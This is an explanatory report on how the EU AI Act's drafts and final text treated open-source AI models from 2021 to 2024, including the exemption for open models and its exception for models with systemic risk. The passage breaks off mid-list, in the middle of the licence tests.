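# The EU AI Act's open-source exemption and its exception for models with systemic risk

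## How the drafts treated open-source AI, 2021 to 2024

The AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, exempts providers of open-source general-purpose AI models from some documentation duties. The exemption does not cover models that pose "systemic risk", the Act's term for large-scale dangers specific to the most capable models.

A general-purpose model, such as the language model behind a chatbot, can do many distinct tasks and go into many different products. Its provider is whoever develops it, or has it developed, and puts it on the EU market under their own name, whether paid or free. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the law on 21 April 2021 and included no rules for these models. The proposal sorted AI by use. It would have banned a few practices, such as social scoring by public authorities, put heavy requirements on "high-risk" uses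 such as sorting job applications, required some transparency for certain other uses, and left the rest alone.

A model is essentially a very long list of numbers, called parameters or weights. Developers choose an architecture and train it on data, which sets the values of the weights. A program then uses them to compute an answer from new input. Releasing the weights means putting the file that contains them online. Anyone with enough hardware can then run the model without going through the developer's servers, and can train it further for a new task at a fraction of the original cost. EleutherAI's *Supporting Open Source and Open Science in the EU AI Act*, a July 2023 position paper by six organisations that build, host or promote open models, reports over 250,000 models on the sharing platform Hugging Face.

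A model is open-weight if its weights can be downloaded, whatever the licence. The drafts used "open-source" more narrowly, for releases that users can "freely access, use, modify and redistribute". BLOOM, a multilingual model from a project of more than 1,200 researchers, was released under a Responsible AI License, which lets anyone download and adapt the model but forbids a list of uses. The coalition's July paper counts BLOOM as open, though it would not qualify under a strict reading of the licence test. Even a permissive licence covers only what the developer has published. Weights reveal little about the data and methods used to produce them, whereas the source code of ordinary software is usually enough to explain how it behaves.

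The European Commission proposes an EU law, then the Council, made up of member states' ministers, and the directly elected Parliament each settle their own amendments. Negotiators for the Council and Parliament meet the Commission in closed sessions called trilogues, and the text they agree on goes back to both institutions for a final vote. Every draft has binding articles, preceded by numbered paragraphs called recitals, which guide interpretation but cannot override an article. Much of the language most favorable to open source was in the recitals.

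### The Commission and the Council, 2021 to 2022

The coalition read the 2021 proposal as covering open-source components, including models, only when someone built them into a high-risk system. BusinessEurope, the employers' federation, likewise understood the Commission's draft to leave out general-purpose AI. Under this reading, a volunteer who put a language model online would not have had to file anything, but a firm that built a recruitment tool on it would have had to file extensive information, including some about the volunteer's model.

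National governments tried to close that gap within about a year. France chaired the Council in the first half of 2022 and proposed a definition of general-purpose AI systems, which officials discussed on 17 May. The definition already covered systems put on the market "in the form of open source software", according to Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, French EU Council Presidency defines requirements for general purpose systems*. The Czech presidency then revised the text several more times. The member states' ambassadors approved it unanimously on 18 November, and the ministers adopted it on 6 December. The ambassadors had settled the wording twelve days before OpenAI released ChatGPT, although accounts of the Act often treat this step as a response to the chatbot.

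The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022) defined a general-purpose AI system in Article 3(1b) as one that its provider intends for "generally applicable functions", such as translation or image recognition. The definition applied however the system reached the market, "including as open source software". Under Article 4a, the duties applied even to a system "placed on the market or put into service as a pre-trained model", with any fine-tuning left to the user, which fairly describes a weights file on Hugging Face. The Council's definition of a provider covered supply "whether for payment or free of charge", so giving the model away did not exempt its provider from the duties.

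Article 4b would have required general-purpose systems with possible high-risk uses to meet the requirements for high-risk systems, but only after the Commission had adapted those requirements in further legislation, due within 18 months of the law's entry into force. Providers would have had to assess their own conformity, keep technical documentation for ten years and pass information to firms building on their systems. Article 4c would have exempted providers that excluded all high-risk uses in the instructions, provided they did so in good faith and had no sufficient reason to expect misuse. They would still have had to act against any misuse they learned of, which is hard to do once other people have copies of the system.

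Under Articles 2(6) and 2(7), the draft Act did not cover systems built solely for scientific research or "any research and development activity regarding AI systems". Open-source developers could rely on these exclusions for research, but they had no exemption of their own.

Objections began before the text was final. In August 2022, Alex Engler of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, criticized the Council's drafts in *The EU's attempt to regulate open-source AI is counterproductive*. BusinessEurope wrote that the "knock-on effect on open source is unknown" and asked for an impact assessment. A week after the ministers' vote, the licensing non-profit Creative Commons pressed for a tailored approach to general-purpose AI, and in particular to the sharing of open-source tools, in *As European Council Adopts AI Act Position, Questions Remain on GPAI* (2022).

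### Parliament's exemption, and the sentence that emptied it

Parliament was slower and was still drafting its position when ChatGPT was released. Corporate Europe Observatory, a Brussels group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, reports in *Byte by byte* (2023) that Parliament's two lead negotiators, Brando Benifei and Dragoș Tudorache, proposed in March 2023 to class as high-risk any system that writes complex text without human oversight. Axel Voss, a conservative member, objected that this would cover harmless activities. Parliament moved instead towards separate duties for the underlying models, which it came to call foundation models.

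By then it was also drafting an open-source exemption. Open Future's *AI Act open source exemption*, a letter to members of Parliament, quotes the wording of 23 March 2023 in a footnote. Under Article 2(5e) of that draft, the Act would not apply to "Free and Open Source AI components" unless a provider marketed them as part of a high-risk system, or of one subject to the Act's bans or transparency rules. A last sentence removed the largest part of the exemption, which "should not apply to fundamental general purpose AI models".

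Eight organisations signed the letter in April: GitHub, Hugging Face, EleutherAI, LAION, Wikimedia, Creative Commons, OpenForum Europe and Open Future. They addressed it to Benifei, Tudorache, Voss and a fourth member, Sergey Lagodinsky. They wrote that an earlier draft had protected open research and development while keeping commercial and high-risk systems under the rules. A vote was due on 26 April, and they asked the four members to delete the last sentence before then.

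Parliament adopted its position on the AI Act on 14 June 2023 by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* procedure file. The adopted text, the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023), kept the sentence excluding foundation models from the open-source exemption but changed "should" to "shall": "This exemption shall not apply to foundation models as defined in Art 3."

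In the March draft, a sentence in Article 28 itself relieved open-source developers of any duty to assist firms that built their components into high-risk systems. The June text also dropped that sentence from the corresponding paragraphs, and its paragraph 2 extended a duty to assist to providers of foundation models. Open-source developers were left with Recital 12c, under which they "should not be mandated" to meet such requirements, though lawmakers encouraged them to publish model cards (short standard descriptions of a model and its limits).

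The other two recitals were more favourable to open-source developers. Recital 12a cited research estimating that free and open-source software contributes €65 to €95 billion to the EU economy, and repeated the exemption without excluding foundation models. Recital 12b said that developing components collaboratively and "making them available on open repositories" should not count as placing them on the market. However, charging a price, selling technical support, running a platform to monetise other services, or using personal data for purposes beyond improving the software might count as commercial activity.

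Article 28b was where the weight lay. Parliament defined a foundation model as one "trained on broad data at scale", designed for generality of output and adaptable to a wide range of tasks, and it shut the licence route expressly: the duties held for models "provided under free and open source licences" as well. Before release, providers had to

- identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law, and document the risks they could not remove;
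- vet their datasets for suitability and bias;
- test the model for performance, predictability and cybersecurity, with independent experts involved;
- limit energy use and build in the means to measure it;
- write documentation for downstream firms, and keep it for ten years;
- set up a quality management system and register the model in an EU database.

Providers of generative models also had to guard against unlawful output and publish a summary of the copyrighted material in their training data.

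The recitals and articles were hard to reconcile. If uploading a model to an open repository did not count as placing it on the market, as Recital 12b suggested, a free upload might never have triggered Article 28b. The coalition saw the ambiguity and planned for the worse reading, that Article 28b would apply. That was prudent, because Article 2(5e) would have been binding on a court, unlike Recital 12b.

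In *Supporting Open Source and Open Science in the EU AI Act*, published on 26 July 2023, Open Future no longer asked Parliament's negotiators to exempt open foundation models outright, and said so explicitly. It proposed that every foundation model put on the market or into service carry baseline duties on risk assessment, data governance, documentation and transparency. The rest of Article 28b would apply only to models in commercial deployment or above a threshold set by a new AI Office. Parliament's own text already referred to a threshold, defining "large training runs" as those needing computing resources "above a very high threshold".

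### The lobbying of 2023

Larger companies also wrote to the negotiators, mostly about other matters. Corporate Europe Observatory used freedom of information requests in Sweden to obtain papers that Google, Microsoft and Meta had sent to member states during the trilogues. Google wanted rules only for the most capable foundation models, and only in high-risk uses. Microsoft wanted references to independent experts removed. Meta, which had released the weights of Llama 2 in July 2023, sent a 134-page table in the negotiators' own format, with a column headed "Meta's suggestion" in place of the one for the draft agreement. The group also counted 97 meetings on AI that senior Commission officials held in 2023 before its report, 84 of them with industry and one with academics. Corporate Europe Observatory (2024) later put the corporate share for 2023 at 78 percent, though these figures measure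 access and don't show whether the meetings changed anyone's mind.

The more relevant lobbyist for open models was Mistral AI, a Paris start-up founded in spring 2023. It had a direct stake in the rules for open foundation models because it released its first model that September under a permissive open-source licence. Social Europe's *Big Tech lobbying is derailing the AI Act* reports that Mistral's co-founding adviser Cédric O, a former French secretary of state for digital affairs, took charge of its EU relations when it opened a Brussels office in summer 2023. O wrote that Parliament's provisions on foundation models were "counterproductive" and in effect prohibited European language models. He also helped initiate an open letter in which 150 European companies warned of disproportionate compliance costs and liability.

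In 2022, while still in office, O told a conference in New York that "we need more regulation". Corporate Europe Observatory reports that France's transparency authority had barred O from lobbying former colleagues in government, and that French senators criticised O's role as a conflict of interest.

In Germany, Aleph Alpha, a start-up that built foundation models, met with ministers and state secretaries 12 times between June and November 2023. In lobbying papers that the German group LobbyControl obtained, the company argued that the law should regulate applications but not models.

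### November and December 2023

ITPro's *France, Germany, and Italy align themselves on AI regulation* recounts that negotiators had by then agreed in principle on tiers, with stricter controls for the most powerful models. France turned against the plan, followed by Germany and Italy. Officials from Parliament walked out of the talks when the three countries pressed Spain, which then chaired the Council, to change course, according to Brussels Signal's *Germany, France and Italy reach agreement on AI rules* (2023). On 10 November the news site Euractiv reported that the whole law was at risk.

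The three governments, Italy, France and Germany, then set out their position in a non-paper (an informal, non-binding document) titled *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023). They opposed "un-tested norms" for foundation models and proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". The compulsory part was a model card for every foundation model, covering such things as the number of parameters, the intended use and the results of bias and security tests. A governance body could check the cards. There would be no sanctions at first, and they could be introduced later only after repeated uncorrected breaches and an impact assessment. The governments also said they were "opposed to a two-tier approach".

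The non-paper does not mention open source; the closest it comes is a passing reference to "openness" in digital markets. An exemption was unnecessary because the non-paper proposed few obligations. Developers of open models would have had to provide a model card, like all other developers.

German ministers were pleased. Volker Wissing, the digital minister, told Reuters, "We need to regulate the applications and not the technology", in a report carried by Inquirer Technology as *Germany, France, Italy reach pact on future AI regulation* (2023). A Parliament official called the paper "a declaration of war" in Euractiv's *France, Germany, Italy push for ‘mandatory self-regulation’ for foundation models* (2023). On 28 November, AI experts wrote to the German government to warn against dropping foundation models from the law. Amnesty International criticised the three governments the next day,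 according to ANSA's *France, Germany, Italy must not undermine AI Act* (2023).

The negotiators reached a deal late on 8 December, after some 36 hours of talks. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, it dropped most of the binding obligations Parliament had proposed and kept mainly transparency rules, with heavier duties only for models above a threshold of training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training. Parliament's Article 2(5e) had denied the open-source exemption to every foundation model. The final Act narrows this exclusion, denying relief from documentation duties only to open-source models with systemic risk.

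The best direct evidence of the lobbyists' influence comes from Stanislas Polu, founder of the French AI company Dust, who attended a dinner with President Macron to which Mistral was also invited. Polu wrote afterwards of saying something one week and seeing the head of state make an announcement based on it the next. His account is evidence of influence on a French announcement, but not on any clause of the Act.

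The match between Aleph Alpha's papers and the German position is weaker evidence of the company's influence than it may seem, because others also wanted to regulate the uses of AI rather than the underlying technology. Microsoft urged the Commission to take this approach in March 2023, according to minutes that Corporate Europe Observatory obtained. OpenAI argued for it in 2022, and the Commission's 2021 proposal was based on it. The three governments also lost on their central points, since the final Act has binding rules for models and has two tiers.

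The open-source clause can be traced more clearly to Parliament. The final recitals repeat much of Recitals 12a and 12b, and the use of a threshold resembles what the coalition had proposed in July. For models on the market, the Act is more lenient on documentation than the coalition had sought, since the coalition's baseline included technical documentation. These similarities do not establish who proposed the final wording, because the negotiators worked behind closed doors and the successive public texts do not identify its source.

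Suspicion about Mistral grew in February 2024, when it announced a partnership with Microsoft that included a €15 million investment. The two companies had been negotiating while Mistral lobbied to soften the Act, according to MLex's *Mistral AI, Microsoft talks overlapped with lobbying EU AI Act*. Green members of Parliament asked the Commission to examine whether Mistral had served as a front for Microsoft's lobbying, and the Commission announced that it would look at the partnership under competition law. The claim that Mistral spoke for Microsoft is an inference from the timing, and Mistral had its own reasons to want lighter rules. Its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, told *Le Monde* that the final Act was "perfectly manageable for us". This could mean that Mistral's lobbying had succeeded or, just as plausibly, that the earlier alarm had been exaggerated.

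None of this reopened the deal. Parliament approved the final text on 13 March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions, according to its summary of the vote, *Artificial Intelligence Act*. The Council approved it on 21 May, and the Act entered into force on 1 August 2024.

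## The case for exempting open-source models and the case against

The dispute over open source began in the summer of 2022, before Parliament had drafted any exemption. It was initially about whether the law should apply at all when someone publishes a model.

### Regulating uses and leaving models alone

In *The EU's attempt to regulate open-source AI is counterproductive* (2022), Alex Engler of Brookings argued that the EU should not regulate open-source AI. His first concern was liability. The Council's draft would have made developers of general-purpose models responsible for risk management, data governance, documentation, accuracy and cybersecurity. Engler thought open-source developers would be right to worry about how regulators in different member states would interpret these requirements. He also found it easy to imagine a company suing the developers of a free model after a disaster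 with a product that used it, though he cited no such suit. But developers who give a model away have no sales revenue to offset even a small legal risk, and they can avoid that risk by not publishing.

Engler also argued that regulating open-source models would bring little benefit. Even if the models were exempt, the Act would cover a firm that used one to screen job applicants or put one into a dangerous product.

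Most of the article is about what Europe would lose. Few institutions could afford to train such a model, which Engler estimated might cost many millions of dollars. Google had released the early language model BERT, and OpenAI had released GPT-2, but he expected companies to release less as they found ways to sell their models. That left a handful of non-profit efforts to release open models, including EleutherAI and the collaboration behind BLOOM, whose model covered 46 languages. Researchers had used open models to show how bias attaches to particular words, to compare how reliably models write code and to measure the carbon emissions from training. If a company offers its model only through an API, an interface that passes queries to the company's own servers, outsiders can see only the model's answers.

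The Council's draft offered open-source developers two possible exemptions, and Engler thought neither would work. One covered models used only for research and development, but open-source developers mostly want to build things that people use. The other covered developers who banned misuse of their model and prevented it, but Engler called preventing misuse after release "completely impossible."

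The text that ministers adopted that December was looser, because its Article 4c exempted providers that ruled out high-risk uses in their instructions. In *FLI Position Paper*, written for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale risks from AI, Brakel and Uuk (2023) wanted the clause deleted for the opposite reason to Engler's. They argued that large companies could shed their duties with a line of boilerplate. A volunteer project could have used the same line, though it would still have had to act on any misuse it learned of. Engler was right that this exemption was insecure, but the Council kept it in its final text.

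Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, replied to Engler on Twitter, in an exchange that VentureBeat reported. Bender wrote that if the law is meant to produce documentation, it matters that only the people who collect the training data can document it thoroughly. This is the best reply to the claim that the Act already covers risky uses, because a firm that sells recruitment software cannot reconstruct a dataset it never saw, however strictly the law regulates recruitment. Bender allowed that a ban on commercial products built on under-documented models might address this problem. Such a ban would not stop private individuals from downloading an image generator such as Stable Diffusion and flooding online spaces with toxic content.

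Engler replied that he wanted to exempt the act of open-sourcing models, not the models themselves once someone put them to use. On malicious use, he told VentureBeat that a model could meet every requirement and still work well in the wrong hands, that developers could release it outside the EU, and that spammers had had browser-automation software for 20 years. He added that a law based on the view that the spread of large models was itself dangerous "would be one thing", but this was not such a law. That was a fair description of the 2022 drafts, but it left open what should follow if legislators came to hold that view.

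Alek Tarkowski, strategy director at Open Future, shared Engler's sympathies but was not persuaded. He wrote on a public mailing list that autumn that the article made a good case for the value of open source but did not explain why it should be exempt from regulation. This is a little harsh, since Engler had also argued that rules applied at release were redundant. But most of the article concerns the benefits of openness, which are mainly a reason for light duties rather than an exemption.

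At the end of the negotiations, in November 2023, Prabhakar (2023) urged lawmakers to regulate high-risk applications rather than models in *The EU AI Act Is a Cautionary Tale in Open-Source AI Regulation*, written for the think tank Center for Data Innovation. Prabhakar cited Stanford researchers who had scored major models against Parliament's draft. Open models did better on disclosing training data and computing power, while closed ones did better on requirements tied to deployment. Prabhakar took this as a reason to drop the duties on open models. The same results could equally support keeping the disclosure rules, which would add little work for developers who already publish this information. *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), an essay on the website fast.ai, also favoured regulating applications but praised the Act's disclosure rules as useful.

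### The claim that the Act would kill open source

Engler wrote of a "chilling effect", but never that the Act would kill open source. A post on the blog Technomancers.ai used stronger language in May 2023, just after Parliament's committees had voted for duties on foundation models. The post said the Act would "ban" American companies from offering generative models through APIs and "sanction" open-source developers, and GitHub as a distributor, if unlicensed models became available in Europe. A forum thread, *EU AI Act To Target US Open Source Software* (2023), copied the post on 13 May, and Digital Scholarship also quoted it.

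Most of these claims were wrong. Baldur Bjarnason, who is not a lawyer, checked them against the committees' text in *The truth about the EU AI Act and foundation models* and found a duty to document and register a foundation model before release, but no ban. Article 2(5) preserved the EU's existing liability protection for hosting services, so GitHub could go on hosting models as before. Bjarnason guessed that the alarmed readers had applied the sentence excluding foundation models from the open-source exemption to every paragraph above it, including the one that protects hosts. On that reading, the Act would also have set aside consumer protection law for foundation models, which lawmakers did not intend.

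The post was right that open-source foundation models were not exempt, and Bjarnason took the resulting duties too lightly. He called them "the sort of stuff you should be doing anyway" and compared them to a vendor's obligations when it sells a large system to an enterprise, but EleutherAI's volunteers were not selling anything.

Ryan Carrier, a critic of open source who runs the certification body ForHumanity, came closest to saying that the Act would kill it. He told Tech Monitor in July 2023 that the Act was the "death of open source", and he called open source an "excuse to take no responsibility and no accountability". He reasoned that companies with legal duties of their own could no longer rely on tools whose makers offered no warranties or indemnities. He was describing a loss of users, and he thought open-source communities could continue if they found a way to take on the liability.

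Open-source organisations were mostly milder in their criticism. GitHub's *How to get AI regulation right for open source* warned that the Act "risks chilling" development. Muñoz Ferrandis (2023), who worked at Hugging Face, used the question "Will the EU AI Act kill open-source AI?" as a heading in *Deciphering Open Source in the EU AI Act*, but did not answer yes. Muñoz Ferrandis thought some duties were unclear and possibly expensive for research labs and small firms, but called others, such as documenting models and datasets, "much needed".

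LAION's *An Open Letter to the European Parliament* went further, warning that the rules could make it "difficult or impossible" to develop open-source foundation models in Europe. LAION is a German non-profit that publishes training datasets, and its supporters included Robin Rombach, who co-developed Stable Diffusion, and the German AI Association. The warning was about rules that treat every foundation model as high-risk, but the committees' text, as Bjarnason quotes it, states that the new duties "do not amount to considering foundation models as high risk AI systems".

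No draft banned open models. There is better evidence for the narrower claim that Parliament's text would have stopped particular volunteer projects.

### Duties in proportion

The eight organisations behind Open Future's April 2023 letter against the foundation-model carve-out held a position similar to Engler's, but not identical. They accepted the rules for commercial and high-risk systems, and wrote that the risks of general-purpose AI "warrant careful regulatory scrutiny".

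Their main example of the burden the carve-out would impose was EleutherAI, which publishes models for others to study and does not deploy them. Its Pythia project trained language models of eight sizes on each of two datasets, 16 models in all, and saved 154 snapshots of each during training so that researchers could study how abilities develop. If every snapshot counted as a model, EleutherAI would have to make 16 × 154 = 2,464 entries in the EU database, which is the source of the letter's "nearly 2500 registrations". By July EleutherAI put the number of variations and snapshots at over 5,000, each needing its own documentation, testing and reporting, and said it could not do such a project again under Parliament's text.

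Both figures depend on counting each half-trained snapshot as a separate foundation model. Parliament's definition did not specify how to count, and a regulator might have accepted one entry for the whole family. It was also doubtful whether the smallest Pythia model, with 70 million parameters, counted as trained "at scale". But EleutherAI would have had to decide whether to publish before any regulator had answered these questions.

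The coalition's July paper, published by EleutherAI, made four practical objections to Article 28b:

- A quality management system, the "biggest obstacle", presupposes a finished product to set the standard by, and staff who know both the law and the engineering.
- Outside auditors cost money, while independent experts can already examine an open model.
- Volunteer groups train on other people's computing clusters, and only the owner can measure and log the energy used.
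- Nobody can say who would keep the records for ten years when a project has no legal existence. EleutherAI itself spent nearly three years as an informal group.

The points about energy and records are strong because a volunteer group could not comply, however willing it was. EleutherAI added that cloud providers treat some of the energy data as proprietary. The other two points depend on a strict reading of the draft, which named independent experts only as an example of an appropriate method for dealing with risks and gave providers "the possibility to experiment" in meeting the quality-management duty. Open Future's *Undermining the foundation of open source AI?* (2023) had counted six uses of the word "appropriate" in Article 28b. Vague wording might have led to lenient enforcement, but only a company with lawyers could risk relying on that, so Open Future feared "regulatory moats" around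 the largest firms.

The coalition nevertheless accepted Parliament's extra rules for generative models, which it included in the baseline duties of its two-tier proposal. It also wanted the AI Office to periodically review the heavier duties and the threshold at which they would apply.

Under the coalition's proposal, a foundation model would carry duties as soon as it is on the market. This differs greatly from Engler's scheme, in which the law would apply to a model only once someone puts it to a covered use, such as recruitment. But the coalition conceded less than it first appears, because in the same paper it asked lawmakers to confirm that putting a component in a public repository does not subject its developer to the Act. A model uploaded for free might therefore have escaped even the baseline duties.

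Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, reached a similar position by different reasoning. In November 2022 it proposed sharing the duties along the supply chain, and warned that placing them all on those who publish open models would reward companies for keeping models closed (Mozilla, 2022). A year later, the Mozilla Foundation's *The AI Act Foundation Models From Gridlock to Go Ahead* suggested that a small company or research non-profit releasing an advanced open model could apply to have certain obligations waived. That would spare the volunteers but not Meta, though an official would have to judge each application.

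In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy came out against binding rules for foundation models. Open Future criticized this position in *The EU should not trust AI companies to self-regulate*, calling the absence of mandatory rules a "gross mistake" that would not benefit open source either.

### No exemption for powerful models

The AI Now Institute, an American research organisation, published the best-known brief for regulating general-purpose AI in April 2023, with more than 50 signatories. Its backers argued that the risks of these models "cannot be effectively mitigated at the application layer", because the original developer chooses the data and the design, and that a standard legal disclaimer should not let a developer escape responsibility. The two camps overlapped. Mozilla Foundation's *AI Experts Say GPAI Poses Serious Risk* lists Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face among the experts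 who led the brief, and Hugging Face signed the letter against the carve-out in the same month.

Open Future's *AI Now Institute policy brief on GPAI* (2023) points out that the brief does not treat open source separately. The "loophole" the brief criticises is the disclaimer. But its argument extends readily to open source, because open-source licences normally disclaim warranty and liability, and a large company can attach one to a model as easily as it can write a warning into the instructions.

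Prabhakar counted Meta's Llama 2 as open source. Amanda Brock, chief executive of the industry body OpenUK, told Tech Monitor that it was not, because Meta restricted who could use and share it and required a paid licence for some very large uses. A strict definition of open source would have kept Llama 2 outside an exemption, but Meta could have chosen a freer licence for its next model. As a safeguard, the coalition wanted the heavier duties to depend on commercial deployment and on the threshold.

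Another argument concerns the small firms that build on other people's models. Future of Life Institute's *Protect the EU AI Act* (2023) describes a foundation model as a "single failure point" whose flaws application developers cannot trace or repair. It cites the European Digital SME Alliance, which raised the point on behalf of 45,000 enterprises. *EU AI Act Open Source Leaders Unite to Protect Open Innovation*, an interview from the coalition's side, claims instead that downstream firms "have the resources needed to comply" and should not impose work on unpaid upstream contributors.

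The Future of Life Institute had in mind a giant developer with small customers, while the coalition had in mind volunteers whose work companies use for profit, and both situations exist. Open Future's *Future of Life Institute open letter for the inclusion of GPAI* (2022) excerpts an October 2022 letter in which ten civil society groups, including the institute, wrote that there were "only a handful of providers" and that all were very well-resourced. EleutherAI and BLOOM had already shown that this was wrong. A small firm can also do more with open weights than with an API, because it can test the model in depth and retrain it. But it still cannot learn what was in the training data unless the developer publishes that.

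The coalition's best example shows why access to training data matters. Lensa, an app that turned personal photos into illustrations, produced sexualised pictures of women. According to the July paper from EleutherAI, a reporter found images in the LAION-5B dataset that made such output more likely. The reporter could find them because LAION had published the dataset, which was used to train Stable Diffusion, the model inside the app.

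Rights holders pressed the same point for their own reasons. In Agence Europe's *AI Act fifteen creative industry organisations want stricter provisions on system transparency*, the fifteen bodies insisted that existing data protection and copyright law would not work unless developers kept and disclosed records of the protected content they used. CIAM's *Europe's creative community urges*, written on behalf of authors and artists, described its signatories as "deeply alarmed" by the push for self-regulation. Neither text addressed open source, but a free licence on a model's weights does not let a novelist find out whether the developer trained on her books. Open-source advocates hardly disputed this. Creative Commons' *CC and Communia Statement on Transparency in the EU AI Act* (2023) asked for general transparency about training data, beyond copyright, and Open Future wanted lawmakers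 to reject objections based on trade secrets.

The open side finds it hardest to answer the argument that release is irreversible. Engler had treated the impossibility of policing a published model as a reason to exempt its developer. His opponents could use the same fact to argue that checks must come before publication, when they can still have an effect. The Future of Life Institute similarly argued that restrictions on developing and distributing a technology can reduce the harm it does "even if it falls into the wrong hands". More recently, the Centre for Future Generations' *Response to the European Open Digital Ecosystem Strategy* stated more bluntly that released weights "cannot be recalled" and that users can remove the safety guardrails with minimal effort.

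Engler answered that developers could publish elsewhere and that a model could comply with the rules and still cause harm. These points have some force against Parliament's draft, since Article 28b let providers document the risks they could not remove and did not clearly forbid them from publishing the model afterwards. Brakel and Uuk wanted stricter rules. Independent auditors would have to certify a model before deployment, and providers would have to check who their customers were throughout a system's life and restrict or withdraw access if necessary. A developer whose weights are on a public website does not know who its users are and cannot withdraw their access. Brakel and Uuk did not explain how the checks would work for open models, although their definition of general-purpose AI explicitly included open-source software. Read literally, their proposal came closer to ruling out open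 release than Article 28b did.

Parliament's negotiators were moving towards rules that covered fewer models. In an October 2023 interview reported in *EU AI Act trilogue to wrangle foundation models, governance issues* (Fleming-Jones, 2023), Dragoș Tudorache said of the foundation-model rules, "I don't see any scenario in which it disappears". But he expected the talks to refine which models the rules covered. ChatGPT would stay in because of how powerful it was. For the rest he wanted technical criteria, and he did not mention licences.

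The Future Society, a non-profit that works on AI governance, had published such criteria a month earlier. *Heavy is the Head that Wears the Crown* (2023) proposed sorting models by how general their capabilities were, using training compute as a stand-in because developers know the figure and can predict it in advance. About 10 providers of cutting-edge models would face every requirement, and about 14 providers of less advanced ones, six of them also in the first group, would face a subset. More than 400 providers of generative AI systems would face fewer still. Most volunteer projects would have fallen well short of the top tier, whatever their licence. The coalition had not asked for an exemption above its own threshold, so by the autumn of 2023 its members and The Future Society differed mainly over where to set the threshold and which requirements a small open developer below it should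 face.

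## What the final Act exempts, and where the exemption stops

Linux Foundation Europe's *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act* lists the final Act's four provisions on open source as Articles 2(12), 25(4), 53(2) and 54(6). The Act treats AI systems, components and general-purpose models differently, so developers first have to work out which they are publishing. A system is something people can use, such as a chatbot with its interface and settings. The model is the file of weights inside it.

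### Systems and components

Article 2(12) looks like the broadest of the four. The Act "does not apply to AI systems released under free and open-source licences", unless someone markets them or puts them into service as high-risk systems, or they fall under Article 5 or Article 50. Article 5 contains the bans, and Article 50 contains the transparency rules, under which providers must tell people when they are talking to a chatbot and must mark synthetic images. Orrick's *The EU AI Act* (2024) calls the exemption "surprisingly limited". That description may even be too generous, because the Act puts few duties on any other kind of system, so a developer who keeps this exemption gains very little from it.

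In June 2026 Parliament and the Council adopted the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the Act. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) explains that the package postpones the rules for high-risk uses such as recruitment to 2 December 2027. The package also bans systems that produce child sexual abuse material, or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban extends to providers who market a system without reasonable safeguards against such output, and they had until 2 December 2026 to comply. The open-source exemption in Article 2(12) does not cover banned systems, so the ban also applies to systems released under a free licence.

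Under Article 25(4), a company that supplies a component for a high-risk system must normally agree in writing with the system's provider on the information and technical help it will give. The paragraph exempts those who publish tools and components under an open licence, but it expressly excludes general-purpose models from that exemption. Read literally, the paragraph would require the developer of a free language model to have a written agreement with every firm that built it into recruitment software, including firms the developer has never heard of.

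### Which models count, and who the provider is

The Act's duties for models apply only to general-purpose models, which it defines by their "significant generality". Because generality is hard to measure, the European Commission offered a rule of thumb in its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*, published on 18 July 2025. The guidelines do not bind providers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

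Under the guidelines, a model is normally general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP (arithmetic operations) and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. A model that meets both criteria but does only one narrow job, such as transcribing speech, is not general-purpose.

The Commission had proposed a lower figure during its consultation. It raised the figure because several of its reference models below 10^23 came from academic groups and research non-profits, and it thought those models unrepresentative of the ones the Act should cover. The higher figure leaves many small research projects outside the rules altogether, whatever their licence.

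The guidelines also cover EleutherAI's question about how to count Pythia's training snapshots. They treat everything a provider does with a model after its main training run starts as part of a single lifecycle, and they don't count stages of development as separate models. Pythia would therefore count as 16 models at most.

The European Commission lists a model's first upload to a public repository for direct download as an example of placing it on the market. A recital in Parliament's 2023 text had suggested that such an upload would not count. On open repositories, the final Recital 103 provides only that using one does not in itself amount to monetisation. A site that only hosts a model's file is not its provider. For a consortium's model, the provider is usually the coordinator.

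A hobbyist might still avoid the Act's obligations, because its definition requires supply "in the course of a commercial activity", whether paid or free. The guidelines leave the question of what counts as commercial to case-by-case assessment. A developer outside the EU can also avoid the obligations by clearly and unequivocally excluding the EU market. If a firm then builds the model into a product and sells that product in the EU, the firm becomes the model's provider.

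### Which duties fall away

Article 53(2) exempts providers of qualifying open-source models from two documentation duties, and Article 54(6) exempts them from the duty to appoint a representative in the EU.

| Duty | Qualifying open-source model | Same model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for the authorities, Article 53(1)(a) | Falls away | Applies |
| Information for firms that build on the model, Article 53(1)(b) | Falls away | Applies |
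| EU representative, for providers based elsewhere, Article 54 | Falls away | Applies |
| Copyright policy, Article 53(1)(c) | Stays | Applies |
| Public summary of training data, Article 53(1)(d) | Stays | Applies |

The duty to cooperate with the authorities under Article 53(3) also still applies. The European Commission's *Article 53* reproduces the consolidated text of 27 July 2026, which includes the Omnibus changes and marks none in this article.

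The recitals explain why the exemption stops here. Recital 102 treats a model as highly transparent if its weights, architecture and usage information are public, so further paperwork on those matters would add little. Recital 104 notes that an open release does not necessarily reveal much about the training data or how the developer complied with copyright law. The exemption therefore does not reduce rights holders' protections on this point. The copyright policy must still include a way to identify and respect their opt-outs from data mining, and the training-data summary must still follow the AI Office's template.

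The exemption helps small groups most. According to the European Commission's questions and answers on the guidelines, the technical documentation covers the training process, the data, the computing resources and the energy consumed. EleutherAI had complained that volunteers could not obtain the energy figures, which they no longer need if their model qualifies.

### The tests for an open release

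A licence qualifies only if it lets anyone access, use, modify and redistribute the model, including modified versions of it. If one of these rights is missing, the provider loses the exemption. The licence may require users to credit the authors or to share their own versions on the same or comparable terms. The provider may also verify who is downloading the model, as a safety measure, but may not discriminate unfairly, for example by country of origin. The European Commission gives four examples of terms that disqualify a licence:

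- a limit to non-commercial or research use;
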